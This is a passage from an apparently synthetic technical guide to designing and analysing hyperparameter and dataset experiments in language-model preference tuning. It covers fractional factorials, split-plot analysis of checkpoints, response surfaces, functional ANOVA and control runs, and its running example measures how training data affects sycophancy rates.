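Four factors with two levels each give 16 combinations, and a full factorial experiment trains all 16 models. The team estimates each main effect by comparing the eight runs at one level with the eight at the other, so every run contributes to every estimate. The team can also estimate all the interactions. Both datasets should have the same number of pairs, because otherwise changing the data would also change the number of updates.

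### Why eight runs are a poor bargain

A half fraction would cut the cost to eight runs. The team tests all eight combinations of D, K and R, and chooses the number of epochs by multiplying the three signs, so E = DKR:

| Run | D | K | R | E | D × K | R × E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
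| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

The last two columns are identical, so the interaction between data and β is aliased with the interaction between learning rate and epochs. The NIST handbook uses the same design as an example and lists two more aliased pairs, which here are D × R with K × E and D × E with K × R. No other choice of eight runs would separate all of the main effects and two-factor interactions, because eight runs allow only seven independent comparisons and there are four main effects and six two-factor interactions.

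This saving makes sense when most interactions are negligible. Here, the team most wants to measure the interaction between data and β, and the learning rate and the number of epochs probably also interact, because both affect how far the model moves. *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020) gives a weak hint of this second interaction. In small networks trained on tabular data, the learning rate became slightly more important with longer training.

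Suppose the interaction between data and β is −8.8 points, as before. If the interaction between learning rate and epochs is +9 points, the estimate will be 0.2, close to zero. If it is −9, the estimate will be −17.8, about twice the true value. Repeating the eight runs with new seeds would measure the sum of the two interactions more precisely but couldn't separate them.

A team that has already trained these eight models can fix the experiment by training four more. It trains on the new data with each of the four configurations it used with the old data. The team then has runs on the new data with all eight configurations and on the old data with four. If interactions among three or more factors are negligible, these 12 runs separate all six two-factor interactions. However, NIST notes that the estimates are less precise than in a balanced 12-run design, and that no runs are left for estimating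 the noise.

### A half fraction that worked

Half fractions work better with five factors. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the architecture and optimizer of a small language model, using 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. Sixteen configurations allow 15 comparisons, exactly enough for the five main effects and ten two-factor interactions. Each of these effects is aliased only with an interaction among three or four factors, which is more likely to be small.

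These were pretraining runs. Fractional designs seem to be rare in preference tuning, where the closest example is probably the grid that Mahadik and colleagues ran on both of their datasets, though it used only one seed.

Two of Sengupta's results would also matter in preference tuning. Adding an attention gate to the unmodified model lowered the loss by 0.019, which looked useful, but the gate's average effect across the 16 configurations was almost zero. An ablation that tested each change alone would probably have kept the gate.

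The second result is that repeating runs revealed more effects. With one seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming that most were zero. This gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs, and only three effects stood out from the noise. The repeated runs gave a standard deviation of 0.0036, and ten effects stood out. The first estimate was too high because many of the effects were not zero.

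### Twenty-four runs with checkpoints

Epochs differ from the other three factors because a single run can supply both levels. The team can train every model for two epochs and save a checkpoint after the first, so it needs to run only the eight combinations of data, β and learning rate. With three seeds each, this takes 24 runs and gives 48 models to evaluate.

No two-factor interactions are aliased in this design. If run averages have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, the interaction between data and β has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a true interaction of −8.8 points would be easy to detect.

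Training separate models for one and two epochs would take 48 runs and 72 epochs in total, compared with 24 runs and 48 epochs for this design. The compute required depends heavily on dataset size. At the rates Mahadik and colleagues report for a 4-billion-parameter model, 24 two-epoch runs would take about 380 H100 GPU-hours on UltraFeedback and about 4,800 on the OLMo 3 data, before evaluation.

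### Two kinds of noise

The two checkpoints from each run aren't independent. If an unlucky data order makes a model unusually sycophantic after one epoch, it will probably still be so after two. The 48 evaluations therefore contain only 24 independent tests of the data, β and learning rate.

Statisticians call this a split-plot design. The name comes from farming, where a researcher might irrigate whole fields differently but try several fertilizers within each field. Here, each run is like a field and each checkpoint is like a part of that field. The analysis needs one noise term for differences between runs and another for differences within a run. NIST's *How can I account for nested variation (restricted randomization)?* warns that using a single term can lead to invalid conclusions.

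Jones and Nachtsheim (2009), in *Split-Plot Designs*, show how badly this can go wrong with an experiment on the corrosion of steel bars. The researchers heated a furnace six times, twice to each of three temperatures, and each time put in four bars with different coatings. The table gives the p-value for each effect, meaning the probability of a result at least as extreme if the effect were zero:

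| Effect | Two noise terms (correct) | One noise term (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Temperature** | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| **Coating** | 0.002 | 0.386 |
| **Interaction** | 0.024 | 0.852 |

At the usual 5% threshold, the incorrect analysis reverses every conclusion. It treats the 24 bars as 24 independent tests of temperature, although there were only six heatings. It also judges differences between coatings against the large variation between heatings, which affected all four coatings equally.

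Counting checkpoints from one run as separate runs is the same mistake, and it would make the effects of the data, β and learning rate look more significant than they are. If a run's checkpoints all share the same error, counting two per run raises the false-positive rate for these factors from 5% to about 17%, and counting ten raises it to more than 50%.

With two checkpoints per run, the correct analysis uses the average of each run's two scores and the difference between them. The 24 averages give the effects of data, β and learning rate. The 24 differences show how much the second epoch changed the score, and whether that change depended on the dataset or settings.

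Adding checkpoints complicates the analysis because neighboring ones tend to be more alike than distant ones. The University of Idaho's *Approaches for Repeated Measures Analysis* explains that the usual split-plot tests may then be invalid, since time cannot be randomized. Lecture slides from ETH Zurich give one solution, which is to reduce each run to a single summary value, such as its average or steepest slope, and analyze that.

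RLHF can add another level to the design because several PPO runs can share a reward model. Suppose a team trains six reward models, three on each of two datasets, and uses each for four PPO runs with different settings. As in the furnace experiment, the sample size for estimating the effect of the data is six reward models, not 24 PPO runs. If the team trains only one reward model per dataset, it can't distinguish the effect of the data from chance differences between reward models, however many PPO runs it adds.

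### A midway checkpoint is not a shorter run

Most schedules lower the learning rate toward the end of training. If the rate rises for the first tenth of a two-epoch run and then falls linearly to zero, it is still at 56% of its peak when the first epoch ends. In a one-epoch run with the same kind of schedule, it would be zero by then.

Both models have had the same number of updates, but the sum of their learning rates is 44% higher for the checkpoint. The checkpoint may have moved further from the reference model, and it hasn't had the small final steps that let a model settle. Comparing the checkpoint with the finished two-epoch model therefore mixes the effect of a second epoch with the effect of finishing the schedule.

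Intermediate results can also be erratic. In one series of UltraFeedback runs by Mahadik and colleagues, the chat rankings of configurations at update 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the rankings at the end of training. At update 144, the correlation was 0.72.

A schedule that keeps the learning rate constant until late in training avoids most of the problem. Sengupta's learning rate rose for 300 updates, stayed constant, and fell only in the last 20% of training. The team can save the model and the optimizer's state after 0.8 of an epoch, then train a copy for another 0.2 while lowering its learning rate to zero. The copy has then received the same training as a one-epoch run, while the original continues to two epochs. This adds 0.2 of an epoch to each run, compared with a full epoch for a separate one-epoch run.

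If the team has to keep its old schedule, it can train a few separate one-epoch models and compare them with the checkpoints. If it doesn't train these models, it should describe the factor as "halfway through training" rather than "one epoch".

### Choosing the levels

To explain a change that has already happened, the team should use the old and new values of each setting. The result then applies to that change and not necessarily to other settings.

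A general claim that one dataset makes models more sycophantic than another needs testing over a wider range of hyperparameter values. NIST's *Process Improvement* similarly distinguishes comparing alternatives under one set of conditions from deliberately varying the conditions to reach a broader conclusion. The values tested should bracket the range in which each dataset works well. If one dataset does best at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and the other at $4\times10^{-6}$, testing $2.5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ would favor the first. Testing $5\times10^{-7}$ and $8\times10^{-6}$ would bracket both optima.

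A small pilot on each dataset can find these ranges. If the best value is at the edge of the range tested, the team should extend the pilot, as Mahadik and colleagues recommend. The main experiment should then use the same hyperparameter levels for both datasets, since different levels would confound data with hyperparameters.

Levels that are too far apart can break a model. The riskiest combination is usually the lowest β with the highest learning rate and the longest training, so it is worth trying first. Suppose one of the eight configurations collapses and scores 60 points lower than it otherwise would. Each main effect compares the average of four configurations with the average of the other four, so the failure shifts every main effect by 15 points.

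### Writing the regression

A regression puts all the effects into one equation. With the two levels of each factor written as −1 and +1, the results of the original four-run example become:

$$\text{rate} = 71.95 + 19.25\,D + 10.0\,K - 2.2\,DK$$

The constant, 71.95, is the average of the four rates. The coefficient of $D$ is half the main effect of the data because $D$ changes by two, from −1 to +1. The coefficient of $DK$ is a quarter of the −8.8-point interaction because $D$ and $K$ each change by two. For the new data and low β, the equation gives 71.95 + 19.25 + 10.0 − 2.2 = 99.0%.

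Some software codes the levels as 0 and 1 instead, which gives a different equation for the same results:

$$\text{rate} = 40.5 + 42.9\,D + 24.4\,K - 8.8\,DK$$

The coefficient of $D$ is now the effect of the data at β = 0.1 rather than half the main effect. Readers need to know the coding to interpret the coefficient.

For the design with 24 runs and two checkpoints, again using −1 and +1, the full equation is:

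$$\begin{aligned} y ={}& b_0 + b_D D + b_K K + b_R R + b_{DK}DK + b_{DR}DR + b_{KR}KR + b_{DKR}DKR + u \\ &+ E\,(c_0 + c_D D + c_K K + c_R R + c_{DK}DK + c_{DR}DR + c_{KR}KR + c_{DKR}DKR) + \varepsilon \end{aligned}$$

Here $y$ is the score of one checkpoint, $u$ is the noise that both checkpoints of a run share, and ε is the remaining noise. The first line describes a run's average over its two checkpoints, and the second describes how the later checkpoint differs from the earlier one. Each line has eight coefficients, so the 24 runs leave 16 degrees of freedom for estimating each kind of noise. The team should fit the equation to both percentages and log-odds, because the interactions depend on the scale.

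### When two levels aren't enough

An experiment that tests each hyperparameter at only two levels can't detect a peak between them. If a behavior appears 40% of the time at a low learning rate, 60% at a medium one and 40% at a high one, testing only the low and high learning rates would show no effect. To check for this, the team can add a few runs for each dataset at the midpoint of both β and the learning rate. If the average of these runs differs from the average of the runs at the outer settings by more than the noise, the response is curved.

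The next step is then to test three levels of β and the learning rate and fit a quadratic response surface for each dataset:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 k + b_2 r + b_{12}\,kr + b_{11}k^2 + b_{22}r^2, \qquad k=\log\beta,\; r=\log(\text{learning rate})$$

The squared terms let the outcome rise and then fall. Each surface has six coefficients, and a three-by-three grid gives nine points to fit them. Comparing the two surfaces shows where each dataset does best and where the dataset that ranks higher changes.

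Mahadik and colleagues fitted surfaces of this kind but treated the estimated peaks only as preferences within the tested grid, because a surface that peaks near the grid's edge provides little evidence about what lies beyond it.

A simpler model may be enough for the log-odds of a behavior. If training comes close to the exact solution, plotting log-odds against 1/β gives a straight line for each dataset, whose slope estimates the reward gap.

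The data can have more than two levels too. If a team varies how much of each kind of pair to include, the shares must add up to 100%, so changing one share means changing at least one other. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) adapts response surfaces to this problem in pretraining. Its optimized designs concentrate on shares of 0%, 50% and 100% instead of spreading the shares evenly, and a team can use them to rank mixtures with fewer small-scale training runs.

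### Functional ANOVA

Teams often have results from dozens of tuning runs that don't form a balanced grid. Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, show how to analyze such results with functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA). They first fit a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, which predicts the outcome for any configuration. They then split the predictions into parts:

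$$\hat y(\theta) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(\theta_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(\theta_i,\theta_j) + \dots$$

The constant $f_0$ is the average prediction over all configurations θ. Each $f_i$ is the effect of one hyperparameter, averaged over the values of the others, and each $f_{ij}$ is the effect of a pair of hyperparameters beyond their separate effects. The importance of a term is its share of the total variance.

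In one test on a topic model, batch size explained 65% of the variation in the model's fit. Another 18% came from an interaction between batch size and a setting that controls how quickly the algorithm forgets old information. The forgetting rate mattered much more when batches were small, which a plot of its average effect wouldn't have shown.

These shares depend on the range of configurations, a weakness Lewontin identified in all analysis of variance. For one set of optimization problems, Hutter and colleagues found that individual settings explained 55% of the variation in a solver's performance across all configurations, but only 5% of the variation in improvements over the default. *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019) reports that a handful of very bad combinations made every hyperparameter look unimportant on its own, and suggests using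 only the better configurations.

Functional ANOVA also works on results from a single dataset, as *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) points out, so a team comparing data with hyperparameters would have to add the dataset as another input to the random forest. The method is then a good way to decide which factors deserve a proper experiment, but it can't separate factors that always changed together in the old runs.

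### Control runs

The factorial design already includes the most useful control, a model trained on the old data with the new configuration. A team that has only its old and new models should usually train this control next, because it splits the total change into the effect of the new configuration and the effect of the new data under that configuration.

A second control uses shuffled labels. For each pair, the team flips a coin to decide which response to mark as chosen, and keeps those labels for the whole run. The prompts, responses and number of updates stay the same, but the labels no longer express a preference. Any change from the reference model then comes from the training process rather than the preferences. If agreement with false claims is 20% in the reference model, 26% after training on shuffled labels and 83% after training on the real ones, the real labels account for 57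 of the 63 points of increase at that configuration.

In theory, random labels shouldn't move the model, because they give a reward gap of zero. But a model can memorize them during training, especially over several epochs, and its final KL distance may differ from that of a model trained on real labels. The team should therefore measure that distance in both runs.

A third set of controls deals with datasets of different sizes. Suppose the old dataset has 60,000 pairs, the new one has 240,000, and the batch size is 128:

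| Run | Pairs | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: old data** | 60,000 | 1 | 469 |
| **B: old data, longer training** | 60,000 | 4 | about 1,875 |
| **C: random part of the new data** | 60,000 | 1 | 469 |
| **D: all the new data** | 240,000 | 1 | 1,875 |

Comparing A with C measures the effect of the data's content at equal dataset size, epochs and updates. Comparing A with D measures the effect of switching datasets at equal epochs, including the effect of the longer training that comes with more pairs. Comparing B with D holds the number of updates equal, though the model in run B trains on each pair four times. If B and D differ from A by about the same amount and in the same direction, longer training could explain the result.

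### A plan for four runs

A team that can afford only four runs should treat all the hyperparameters as one factor and test both datasets with both complete configurations:

| | Old configuration | New configuration |
|---|---|---|
| **Old data** | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| **New data** | Run 3 | Run 4 |

This separates the data from the hyperparameters as a group. It can show whether further runs are worth doing to find out if β, the learning rate or the number of epochs was responsible, but it can't identify which one was. If runs 1 and 2 produce similar behavior, and so do runs 3 and 4, the team can concentrate on the data.

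All four runs should use the same training code, reference model, prompts and judge. That usually means retraining the old model instead of reusing its published scores. If the datasets differ in size, training on a random sample of the larger one, equal in size to the smaller, will keep the number of updates the same within each configuration.

Repeating only the old and new models' training runs wouldn't separate the causes, and testing three factors in four runs would alias each main effect with an interaction.

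The plan's main weakness is noise. With one seed per cell, it would probably miss a modest interaction, and the team would have to take the standard deviation from earlier repeats of a similar recipe. If the first four runs suggest an important interaction, running a second seed for all four cells is more useful than adding a new factor.

### Would small models give the wrong answer?

The results of even a well-designed experiment may not apply to a larger model. In the runs by Mahadik and colleagues, the best hyperparameter settings often changed with model size, so a result from 24 models with 1 billion parameters each may not hold for a model fifty times the size.

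Small models may be a better guide to whether the labels cause a behavioral change than to which configuration is best for a large model. The labels could push small and large models in the same direction even if their best learning rates differ. The size of the effect could still differ, especially if the small reference model agrees with false claims far more often than the large one.

The safest plan is to use small models to test the code, estimate the noise and drop factors that seem to have no effect, then repeat the four-run plan at the target size. This is often affordable. At the rate Mahadik and colleagues report, training a 14-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback four times, for one epoch each, would take about 73 H100 GPU-hours. If the four rates show the same pattern at both sizes, the more extensive experiment on small models becomes more credible. If they don't, the team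 should trust the four runs on the large model.

When a model is too large for even four full training runs, shorter runs at the target size are probably a better guide than full runs of a small model. Shorter runs don't show what happens later in training, so the team should limit its conclusion to the training length it tested.

### What every ablation should report

Much of the uncertainty in published ablations comes from missing details that cost almost nothing to include:

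- the number of pairs, epochs and updates in each run, along with the batch size;
- β, the form of the loss, and the learning rate with its full schedule;
- how the researchers chose the settings, on which dataset, and how many configurations they tried for each;
- the result of every run, including failures, and not only averages or differences;
- the number of seeds, and what each seed changed;
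- the KL distance of each final model from the reference model, per response or per token;
- any factors that changed together, and any interactions that the design can't separate.
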